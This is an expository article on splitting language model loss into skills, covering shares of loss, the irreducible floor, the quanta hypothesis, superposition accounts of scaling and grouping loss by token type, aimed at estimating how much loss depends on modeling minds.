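# Splitting language model loss into skills, and estimating how much of it depends on modeling minds

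## Next-token loss and what a share of it means

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a large collection of human writing and track its progress with the loss, a single number that measures how badly it predicts that writing on average. The loss reflects everything the model does well or badly, including spelling, grammar, facts about chemistry, the plot of a story and the habits of one author. Researchers have several methods for splitting it into parts that belong to separate skills. One such part would be whatever depends on modeling minds, that is, on representing what a writer or a character believes, wants or knows. Stating how large that part is requires choosing a total to compare it with, and more than one total can be derived from the loss.

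### One prediction and its loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, holds 100,278 tokens, and that tokens average 4.79 characters each on web text. At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns to do this from a large corpus in a stage called pre-training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts this stage with post-training, which later adapts the predictor to useful tasks.

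Suppose a text reads "Anna leaves her keys in the drawer and goes out. Ben moves them to the shelf. Anna comes home and looks for them in the", and the next token is "drawer". A model's loss on this token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "drawer". If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 2 bits using base-2 logarithms, or about 1.39 nats using natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss would be 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 6.6 bits at 0.01.

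The probability a model gives to a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. Because the loss is logarithmic, the loss on the passage is the sum of the losses on the tokens. The loss can also be read as a code length. A compression program that used the model's probabilities would need about 2 bits to store "drawer" in the first case. Scheibner and colleagues connect this to a game in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess missing text so that he could estimate how predictable English is.

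The loss that papers report is an average over many tokens. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an average over every position in a stretch of text, from the second token, which the model predicts from the first, to the last, which it predicts from all the others. Researchers usually take the average on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Averaging reduces the contribution of rare skills. For example, a skill that saves 2 bits on one token in a hundred lowers the mean loss by 0.02 bits.

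The mean loss depends on the corpus and on how the text is split into tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B's loss in bits per character is clearly higher on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia articles. Loss per token also rises as tokens get longer, which makes models with different vocabularies hard to compare, so many papers divide by characters or bytes instead (in plain English text, a character takes one byte). *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives 2.56 nats per token for its texts, or roughly 1 bit per character at the three to four characters per token that it assumes.

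### Gradients and checkpoints

A model's predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. For any one token, the gradient lists how fast the loss on that token would change if each parameter moved slightly. Together, these rates give the direction in which small parameter changes would alter that loss fastest. Training averages the gradients over a batch of tokens, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the step.

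A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters that its developers save partway through training. By scoring the same token at a series of checkpoints, a researcher can see when its loss fell. Scheibner and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. Its loss after short contexts quickly neared its final value, while its loss after long contexts improved much more slowly. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also compares checkpoints, but it measures accuracy instead of loss and uses stories much like Anna's. Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, whereas the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 became sensitive to verbs that mention a character's belief only late in the first stage of its pretraining.

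Checkpoints from the middle of a training run need some care because they have not been through the cooldown, the period at the end of most runs when updates to the model become smaller. For this reason, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained a separate family of small models, with a cooldown for each amount of training data.

### Three meanings of "share"

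The share of the loss that a skill accounts for can mean any of three fractions. The remaining share is the fraction of the model's current loss that would go away if the model mastered the skill. The achieved share is the fraction of the model's reduction in loss, relative to a simpler baseline predictor, that came from the skill. The improvement share is the fraction of the difference in loss between two models that the skill explains. The two models are usually a smaller and a larger one, or an earlier and a later checkpoint.

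The three can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same skill in the same model. In an invented example, the baseline has a loss of 9.5 bits per token, a small model 4.0 and a large model 3.5. Spelling common words saves 3 bits per token on average, and the small model has already fully learned this skill. Tracking what characters know saves little so far, because few tokens depend on it and both models are poor at it.

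| Invented figures, in bits per token | Spelling common words | Tracking what characters know |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the small model | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Saved by the large model | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Saved by a perfect predictor | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Achieved share, large model (of 6.0 bits) | 50% | 2.5% |
| Improvement share, small to large (of 0.5 bits) | 0% | 20% |
| Remaining share, large model (of 3.5 bits) | 0% | 10% |

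One could truthfully report either that tracking characters makes up a fortieth of what the large model has learned, or that it makes up a fifth of what the model gained from its larger size. Spelling makes up most of the first total and none of the second. The example also assumes we already know how many bits each skill saves, which is the hardest thing to find out.

The achieved share depends heavily on the baseline. The crudest baseline spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and with 100,278 tokens it loses 16.6 bits on every token. A more common choice is the unigram predictor, which ignores context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a unigram predictor with the true frequencies is still perfectly calibrated, since tokens it rates at 5% do turn up 5% of the time. The 0.15 bits that the large model saves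 by tracking characters give an achieved share of about 1% against the uniform baseline, 2.5% against the 9.5-bit baseline, and 10% against a stronger, hypothetical baseline that counts short phrases and loses 5.0 bits. A weak baseline makes any subtle skill look negligible because the model's gains on frequent words and simple grammar are so much larger.

### The unknown floor

No predictor can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text, because writers have real choices. If a story reports a fair coin toss, the best possible prediction gives "heads" and "tails" a half each and loses 1 bit whichever comes. The loss of any model is therefore a sum of two terms, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write as

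loss = H(next token | context) + mean KL(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities).

The first term is the conditional entropy, or irreducible loss, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reducible loss. It is the extra loss, in bits, that arises because a model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and a better model could remove it.

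The size of a measured loss is not enough to tell how much of it is reducible and how much is floor. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, illustrate this with a classic sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Asked who feared violence, a model that gives the two groups equal probability loses 1 bit, the same as on the coin toss. All of that bit is reducible, because a human reader is certain that the councilmen did, whereas the coin-toss bit is all floor. Arora and Goyal conclude that reducible loss and floor can't be separated from the corpus alone, "without asking humans". Asking humans settles only the cases where they are sure, because a very good predictor might find regularities that people miss.

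Researchers usually estimate the floor by training models of many sizes, fitting a power law plus a constant to their losses, and taking the constant as the floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) does this for several kinds of data. The method worked well for images of 8 by 8 pixels, where fits against model size and computing power gave floors of 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. For language, even the losses of the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate, and the paper's formula for language has no floor. Later language fits do include one. Arora and Goyal quote 1.61 nats per token from the curve for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models, and add that the value depends on how the text is split into tokens. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) warns that such fitted limits are sensitive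 to which models are included and to the form of the equation.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results. The largest model they tested from the Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters, has a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on recent web text. They estimate the floor at 0.317, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, so between 25% and 42% of the model's loss is reducible. If poor modeling of characters accounted for 0.01 nats per byte, a made-up figure, that would be 2.2% of the model's whole loss but anywhere from 5% to 9% of its reducible loss.

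Even an exact fit would give the floor for only one context length, because the floor falls as the context gets longer. Cagnetta and colleagues build their theory on this decline and on the principle behind it, that extra context never makes an ideal predictor worse. On web text, the losses that Scheibner and colleagues measured were still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, and they consider their data consistent with a floor that eventually reaches zero. But losses on poems seemed to approach a true plateau. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more context could resolve and a "subjective" part that no context could. Much of the information about a writer that would help prediction plausibly belongs to the first part. For example, an argument on page 90 that looks like a free choice may be quite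 predictable to someone who has read page 3.

Any model's loss is an upper bound on the floor, and these bounds have fallen considerably. *LLMZip* (2023) cites Cover and King's estimate of 1.3 bits per character for English, while Delphi's loss is 0.64 bits per byte, though on different text. A stronger model's loss also gives a minimum for the reducible loss of a weaker one. A Pythia model with 405 million parameters has a loss of 0.588 nats per byte on nearly the same passages as Delphi, so at least 0.14 nats per byte of its loss, about a quarter, must be reducible, since Delphi avoids it. No comparable method bounds the floor from below. Researchers who need an estimate for a single context sometimes treat a much larger model as if it were the ideal predictor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do so in part of their work, and they found that the size of their result depended on which larger model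 they chose.

The achieved and improvement shares mostly avoid this problem, because each is divided by a difference between two measured losses, so the floor cancels out. The remaining share has the problem even if it is divided by the whole loss instead of the reducible part. Its numerator is the number of bits the skill could still save, which depends on how well a perfect predictor would do on the tokens concerned. Nobody knows this for real text, so the perfect predictor's row in the example table was made up. If its value had been 0.30 instead of 0.50, the remaining share for tracking characters would have been about 4% instead of 10%, with no change in either model.

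### Why anyone wants the figure for minds

Pretraining shapes a model only through the loss. If a model already gives heads and tails equal probability on the coin toss, the gradients from the two outcomes cancel over many tosses. A steady push comes only from loss that the model could still remove. Most text has a human author with beliefs, goals and norms, so a model could plausibly lower its loss by representing them, although it might get much of the same benefit from simpler cues such as topic and stock phrases. A large share of loss that depends on modeling minds would suggest that next-token prediction already pushes a model hard to represent what people think and value, before developers deliberately shape its behavior. A small share would weaken that case but not rule it out. Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept getting better at classifying pictures after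 their loss had come close to the floor, and suggested that the last few bits may carry a good deal of meaning. Arora and Goyal make a related argument for language, where most of the loss is entropy and a tiny fall in the total can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

We can only answer the question of how much loss depends on modeling minds for a particular corpus, a particular model, and a baseline or second model to compare it with. The answer is an estimate, with its uncertainty, of how many bits depend on representing a mind. These can be bits the model has saved relative to the baseline, bits it has gained over the second model, or bits it could still save.

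## The quanta hypothesis: loss as a sum over discrete skills

Larger language models trained on more text reach a lower loss. Over a wide range of sizes the loss roughly follows a power law, so each doubling in size removes about the same fraction of the loss above the floor. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. One model may fail almost every problem of some type while a model several times its size solves most of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many such jumps, each too small to show up in the mean. Their proposal, the quanta hypothesis, is the best-known reason for expecting the loss to divide into skills.

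### The three conjectures

A quantum, in this sense, is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill. It might be one remembered fact, or a small procedure such as continuing a list of numbers. The name comes from Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. (Engineers also speak of "quantizing" a model when they store its parameters with fewer digits, which is unrelated.) The hypothesis consists of three informal conjectures:

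- Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta lower the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order, the Q Sequence. Well-trained models learn them in that order, so a larger model simply gets further down the list.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The use frequency of a quantum is the fraction of tokens whose prediction it improves.

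The conjecture that skills are discrete matters most for splitting the loss into skills. If skills were discrete but their use frequencies followed a different pattern than the hypothesis assumes, the loss curve would change shape, but a researcher could still measure each skill's share of the loss. If skills are not discrete, any list of them partly reflects the choices of whoever made it.

### From use frequencies to a power law

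Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let pₖ be the use frequency of quantum k. The conjecture about frequencies then reads

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k, makes the frequencies add up to 1. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

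The derivation needs two simplifying assumptions. One is that each token depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after inherited traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on one gene. The other is that every quantum helps equally wherever it applies: the average loss on its tokens is b before the model learns it and a afterward. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a mean loss of

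Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

Because all the frequencies together make 1, this simplifies to

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

So the loss has a floor a, and what remains above the floor is proportional to the combined use frequency of everything the model has not yet learned. An integral approximates that sum well. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α / α, and therefore

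Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The loss above the floor falls as n^−α. The exponent α is one less than the exponent of the use frequencies because the loss sums over the tail of those frequencies.

The assumption of equal benefit is convenient but not essential. In one variant, a model without the quantum can only predict the token at its overall frequency, so its loss is −log pₖ, and learning the quantum brings that loss to zero. Rarer quanta then reduce loss more each time they apply, and the result is the same power law multiplied by a slowly growing logarithmic term. In another variant, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor, and the loss is again a power law plus a constant.

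Under the equal-benefit assumption, quantum k's share of the removable loss equals its use frequency, pₖ. A model that has learned nothing can reduce its loss by b − a in total, and quantum k accounts for (b − a)pₖ of that. If the quanta that represent beliefs and desires had use frequencies adding up to 1%, they would account for 1% of the removable loss. But nobody has a list of the quanta, let alone their frequencies.

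### Parameters, data and training steps

The number of parameters, training tokens or training steps can each limit how many quanta a model learns, and each limit gives an exponent. No one can count the quanta in a real model, but these three numbers can be counted, so researchers can check the exponents experimentally.

Suppose first that network size limits how many quanta a network can learn, and that every quantum takes up C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta. Substituting N/C for n, the loss above the floor falls as N^−α, with the same exponent as before.

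Suppose a model has plenty of parameters but limited data, and it learns a quantum only after training on τ examples that use it. A dataset of D examples contains about D·pₖ that use quantum k, so the last quantum the model learns is the quantum n for which D·pₙ = τ. Since pₙ is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

If the number of training steps is the limit, and the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used, then a quantum used half as often takes twice as long to learn. If the most used quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T·n^(α+1). After S steps the model has learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, so the exponent is again α/(α+1).

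The theory therefore predicts that the data exponent should equal the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with exponents from earlier studies and found them too messy to confirm or refute it. They also acknowledge that the theory treats parameters and data as separate limits, whereas in practice larger networks learn more efficiently and developers can trade parameters off against data.

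### What an exponent of 0.083 implies

For the Pythia models, a family of open language models in a range of sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083. With this value, doubling the number of quanta removes about 5.6% of the reducible loss (1 − 2^−0.083). Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta (2^(1/0.083)).

The use frequencies are just as spread out. The normalizing constant ζ(1.083) is about 12.6, so the most used quantum would matter on about 8% of tokens and the ten most used together on about 22%. The top 400 account for only 42% of all use, and the top million for about 70%. Reaching 90% would take around 630 billion quanta. Even if a researcher correctly identified the 400 most used skills, more than half of the learnable loss would remain unexplained.

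The formula also gives the rank of any skill if we know how often it is used. A skill that helps on one token in 10,000 would come about 475th in the Q Sequence, and a skill that helps on one in a million about 33,000th. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting new capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help with prediction in the training corpus. This method could be applied to tracking what a character knows, if someone could first find the tokens on which that skill helps.

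These figures depend heavily on α, and α depends on the floor. The value 0.083 comes from fitting a power law to the mean loss, which assumes a floor of zero. Yizhou Liu, a physicist at MIT, argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that early fits of this type gave biased exponents. The Chinchilla analysis, which did fit a floor, found exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Using 0.34 in the same formulas changes the figures considerably.

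| | α = 0.083 (Pythia, no floor) | α = 0.34 (Chinchilla, fitted floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss removed by doubling the quanta | 5.6% | 21% |
| Increase in quanta needed to halve the reducible loss | about 4,200 times | about 8 times |
| Share of all use from the 400 most used quanta | 42% | 89% |
| Predicted exponent for data or steps | 0.077 | 0.25 |
| Measured exponent for data or steps | 0.037 to 0.06 | 0.28 |

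Depending on the choice of floor, 400 skills explain either less than half of what there is to learn or nearly nine tenths of it. The quanta hypothesis does not favor either value, since α is a property of the text that researchers have to measure. The predicted data exponents are roughly right but not exact in either column. The Pythia losses fell more slowly with training steps than the theory allows, and Chinchilla's fell slightly faster with data.

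### A dataset built out of quanta

To test whether the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem that satisfies all three conjectures by design. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The last 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. Subtask 17, for example, might use positions 4, 31 and 90.

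Partial knowledge barely helps with this odd-or-even question, known as parity. A network that has learned two of the three positions still does no better than chance, because the third bit flips the answer half the time. Each subtask is therefore a good model of a quantum. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α set to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,400.

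Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on this problem. They varied the layer's width from 10 to 500 units and the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. In separate runs with unlimited examples, they tracked the loss over 200,000 steps. On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly towards zero. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, so the mean loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly and didn't show the separate drops.

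The exponents matched the theory less well. With α at 0.4, the loss should fall with training steps at an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues traced part of the gap to learning times. A subtask half as common should take twice as long to learn, but the time grew only as the 0.81 power of rarity, so the network learned rare subtasks faster than predicted. Putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. Some of the rest may arise because the formula assumes an infinite tail of quanta. Here the loss reaches zero once the network knows all 500 subtasks, which makes the curve steeper well before that point.

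Other predictions were also off. The exponent for parameters was somewhat below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was well above the prediction at small α. Michaud and colleagues attribute the high data exponent to stopping each run when test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it was going to learn. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with data roughly as the theory predicts.

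So a smooth power law can be made up of hundreds of sudden gains, at least in synthetic data. The experiment cannot show that this is true of text. Its designers separated the subtasks, labelled each input with the subtask it needed, and chose a problem where a partial solution doesn't help. Real text has no such labels, and partly knowing what a sentence requires usually does help.

### Loss curves for single tokens

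For the comparison with real text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens held out from the Pile, the models' training text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that translate tokens into the model's internal vectors and back. The mean losses of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not follow the trend, so they left it out of the fit.

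The distribution of losses across tokens departs from the simple theory. If each token depended on one quantum and all quanta helped equally, losses would cluster around two values, a for tokens whose quantum the model has and b for the rest. In Pythia, losses close to zero are by far the most common, and larger models predict a growing fraction of tokens almost perfectly, which fits the idea that quanta accumulate. But losses don't cluster around a second value, and most of the mean loss comes from a broad range of tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. This is a problem for any method that studies only well-predicted tokens, such as QDG, which groups tokens by their gradients, because those tokens make up very little of the remaining loss.

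As models get larger, the loss on some tokens stays high across several sizes and then falls in one step to almost zero. On others it declines a little with every increase in size. Most tokens lie between these extremes and improve at several sizes. If the quanta hypothesis holds and scaling only adds quanta, a token whose loss improves several times must benefit from several quanta. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic, after traits such as height that many genes influence. On this reading, most tokens in ordinary text are polygenic, so the derivation's simplifying assumption that each token benefits from a single quantum is false for most of what a language model predicts.

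The story of Anna's keys from the previous section illustrates how this could happen. To give "drawer" a high probability, a model has to expect a place after "in the", pick out the drawer and the shelf as the two places the story has mentioned, and then use the fact that Anna was out when Ben moved the keys. Models of different sizes might acquire these abilities one by one, and the loss on the token could fall from 9 bits to 3, then to 1, then to 0.2 (invented figures). The last drop comes from knowing what Anna believes, but that ability would reduce the loss much less in a model without the other two. Michaud and colleagues concede that treating quanta as independent leaves out dependencies like this one, and say that a hierarchy in which some quanta depend on others may be more realistic. These dependencies also make it ambiguous how many of the saved bits belong to each skill, which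 is a serious obstacle to calculating the share that depends on modeling minds.

The token curves are weaker evidence for discrete learning than they look. Each of the seven models is on average about 2.6 times the size of the next smaller one, so a token that improves "suddenly" between two neighboring models could have improved gradually over the range between them. Two models of the same size that start from different random parameters also won't have the same loss on every token, so with only one model per size, a lucky result can look like a sudden improvement. Michaud and colleagues raise this problem and suggest training several models at each size to see whether the average curve for an apparently monogenic token is still abrupt.

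Smooth curves have the opposite problem, because a gradual decline in loss is expected both from fifty small quanta and from no quanta at all. As long as a defender of the hypothesis can call any smooth token "highly polygenic", such curves can't be evidence against it. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they grant that treating scaling as a smooth process underneath "could be more parsimonious". They also cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that many reported jumps in ability come from the choice of measure. For example, a model's probability for the right answer may rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 as the model grows, while a test that scores only its top answer records a sudden change from wrong to right.

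### Other accounts of the same curve

Marcus Hutter derived a power law from a list of discrete things to learn in 2021, before the quanta hypothesis was proposed. His learner acquires a feature the first time it appears in the training data. If the features have power-law frequencies, the expected error falls as a power law in the amount of data. The error of any single learner fluctuates a lot because when each rare feature first appears is a matter of chance. Michaud and colleagues require many examples per quantum instead of one, which evens out the fluctuations. They also extended the idea to the number of parameters and applied it to real language models. Hutter's theory is a precedent for their arithmetic, but it is not independent evidence that language has such features.

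An older approach, which Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed, treats the network as an approximation to one continuous function instead of a collection of skills. The approximation is like covering a curved surface with flat tiles. More tiles follow the curves better, but the number needed for a given accuracy grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If the data effectively vary along D dimensions, the error falls as N^(−c/D), where N is the size of the network and c depends on the pieces from which the network builds its approximation. For the common type of network that builds its function from flat pieces, c is at least 4. If c is exactly 4, an exponent of 0.083 would correspond to data with about 48 effective dimensions, and Chinchilla's 0.34 to about 12. In this account, increasing the network's size improves the whole approximation at once, so a token's loss should usually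 fall gradually, and the share of the loss that belongs to grammar depends entirely on which tokens we decide to count as grammar.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derived both pictures from one model of data based on percolation theory, the mathematics of randomly filled grids. When only a few cells of a large grid are filled, they form small separate clusters. Once the filled fraction passes a threshold, one cluster stretches across the entire grid. In Brill's model, each cell is a possible input, and neighboring cells belong to the same cluster if the same function gives the right answer for both, so each cluster is a subtask. At the threshold, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and Brill identifies these clusters with quanta. Well above the threshold, a single function covers most of the data, and the problem becomes one of smooth approximation.

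Brill's model explains why use frequencies should follow a power law, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. It also changes what it means to learn a quantum, because the network must still approximate a function within each cluster, and it can do so roughly before it does so well. Skills would then be distinct even though a model learns each one gradually, and the smooth token curves in Pythia would be less of a problem for splitting the loss into skills.

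The predicted exponent is harder to reconcile with language. For data with many dimensions, cluster size falls as the inverse square of rank, which means an α of 1. Doubling the number of quanta would then halve the reducible loss, and the 400 most used quanta would account for more than 99% of all use. Measured exponents for language are far smaller than 1. The comparison is indirect because Brill counts a model's effective degrees of freedom instead of its parameters and leaves open how to convert between them. Brill's experiments used artificial data from percolation simulations, so it is unknown whether text is below, at or above the percolation threshold.

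### Superposition as the rival explanation

The most developed alternative came from the same university and shares an author, Ziming Liu, with the paper that introduced quanta. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes much of the loss to crowding. A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions, called the model's width. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the model can represent them all only if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

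They studied this with a toy network that compresses a long list of features, some more frequent than others, into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training or, in their version, can also keep them large. When there was little overlap, the network represented about m of the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest. Its loss was then close to the total frequency of the ignored features, which is equivalent to the sum over unlearned quanta. The loss also followed the same law, falling with an exponent near α when the feature frequencies fell with exponent α+1.

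With strong overlap, the network represented every feature, but none of them perfectly. When one feature was active, the readouts for the others picked up a faint false signal. In a space of m dimensions, the square of the typical overlap between crowded directions is about 1/m, and the loss fell as roughly 1/m too. This was true whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell linearly, and only very steep power laws changed the exponent. For language, with Pythia's use frequencies, whose exponent would be 1.083, each doubling of width would reduce the loss by 5.6% in an ideal network without overlap and by half in a network with strong overlap.

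Liu and colleagues then analyzed four families of open language models and found that all of them show strong superposition and that loss falls as a power of width, with an exponent close to 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the fitted exponent as 0.91 ± 0.04 and warns against reading too much into the match. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined the last part of the model, which turns its internal vector into probabilities for the next token, so their measurements provide little evidence about what causes the loss elsewhere in the network. The review recommends testing whether the amount of interference predicts how the loss responds to deliberate changes in width or feature frequencies.

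In his later essay, Liu combined the width result with two others. Extra layers, he argues, mostly average out one another's errors, which makes the loss inversely proportional to depth. The final step that turns scores into probabilities slows learning, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The sum of these three terms and a floor, fitted to about 200 Chinchilla data points, came within 0.4% of the measured losses on average. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, against predicted values of 1, 1 and 1/3. When width and depth increase together, the number of parameters grows as the cube of either, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameters, which agrees with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34.

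In discussing quanta, Liu concludes that explanations based on power laws in the data are right for linear models trained on squared error, which resemble a basket that holds a limited number of bricks. He compares a language model to a bottle of compressed gases. Everything is in the bottle at once, and a larger bottle relieves the pressure on all of it.

The fit's seven adjustable numbers weaken this case, as does the decision to add the terms together, which Liu describes as partly heuristic. On the Chinchilla exponents alone, the two theories do about equally well. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quanta hypothesis predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and Liu predicts 0.33. The original Chinchilla value of 0.28 is closer to the quanta prediction, while Liu's refitted value of 0.30 is closer to his own. Liu's theory has the advantage of deriving both exponents, whereas the quanta hypothesis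 needs a measured value of one to predict the other. But aggregate exponents don't distinguish well between theories, since several quite different mechanisms can produce a power law with an exponent of around a third.

The accounts also differ somewhat in scope. Liu and colleagues distinguish the representation of tokens and concepts, which they study with a toy network, from the learning of skills and grammar, which they assign mainly to the layers in between. A model could have crowded representations and still acquire particular procedures abruptly. Liu and colleagues also found that these in-between layers make small, similar updates instead of building on one another's results. This is stronger evidence against quanta, because it is hard to reconcile with a model assembled from indivisible modules.

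The disagreement matters in practice for the improvement share. On the quanta hypothesis, a larger model's advantage comes entirely from quanta the smaller one lacks. These tend to be rare, so a seldom-used skill such as tracking what characters know could account for a good part of the advantage. Under strong superposition, everything the smaller model represents gets somewhat clearer as the width grows, so common and rare skills all improve in proportion to their remaining error. A token-level comparison of two models could in principle tell these patterns apart, because tokens that need only common skills should stop improving from one model to the next on the quanta hypothesis, but keep improving along with the others under strong superposition.

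## Grouping the loss by kind of token

A researcher can divide up a model's loss on a text by sorting the tokens into groups and adding up the loss in each. The group losses always sum to the total, whichever theory of why loss falls with scale is right. The drawback is that this gives the loss for kinds of token, such as nouns or rare words, rather than for skills.

### The grouping identity

The procedure needs a model, some held-out text and a rule for sorting tokens:

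1. Run the model on the text and record its loss on every token.
2. Assign each token to exactly one group.
3. For each group, multiply the fraction of tokens it contains by its mean loss.

If group g contains a fraction f_g of the tokens and has a mean loss of L_g, the mean loss over the whole text is

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + f₃L₃ + …

The identity is exact because multiplying each product by the number of tokens in the text gives the summed loss of one group, and every token belongs to exactly one group. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) writes the identity with one group per vocabulary entry. Dividing a group's product by L gives the group's share of the loss.

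When two models predict the same tokens, each group makes up the same fraction of the tokens for both, so the difference between their losses can also be split by group. Each group contributes its fraction times the drop in its mean loss. The invented example below uses the same totals as the first section, 4.0 bits for the small model and 3.5 for the large one.

| Invented figures, losses in bits | Fraction of tokens | Mean loss, small model | Mean loss, large model | Contribution, small | Contribution, large | Reduction |
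|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words and punctuation | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Names | 0.05 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Other content words | 0.30 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 2.10 | 1.89 | 0.21 |
| Later pieces of split words | 0.15 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| All tokens | 1.00 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Names account for 5% of the tokens, 9% of the large model's loss and 26% of its improvement over the small model. Punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" account for half of the tokens but only a fifth of the improvement.

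The sum comes out right only if every token is counted exactly once, which takes some care because grammatical labels apply to words, while models predict tokens. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) labels the words with a standard tagging program and gives each token the label that covers most of its characters. It then excludes tokens with no majority label or an unknown one. For the parts to add up, those tokens need a group of their own. Two models with different vocabularies also split the text in different places, so they can't be compared token by token. Kim adds up the losses on the pieces of each word and compares the models word by word.

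### Many easy tokens, few expensive ones

The loss is spread very unevenly over tokens, which affects any grouping of them. On the 10 million tokens that Michaud and colleagues examined, the Pythia models predict many tokens almost perfectly, and most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on model size. The fraction of tokens with a loss of about zero grows with training and with model size.

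One token with a loss of 7 bits adds as much to the total as 700 tokens with a loss of 0.01 bits each. A group's share of the loss therefore depends mostly on how many high-loss tokens it contains. Low-loss tokens matter more for the achieved share, since the loss on a token the model now predicts perfectly may have fallen by many bits.

### Word frequency

Kim trained models with 85 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and varied only the vocabulary size, from about 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The 2,500 most frequent words make up 74.4% of this text and account for nearly 75% of the loss. The rarest 20,000 words have an average loss of 11 to 13 nats per occurrence, but they occur too rarely to add much to the total.

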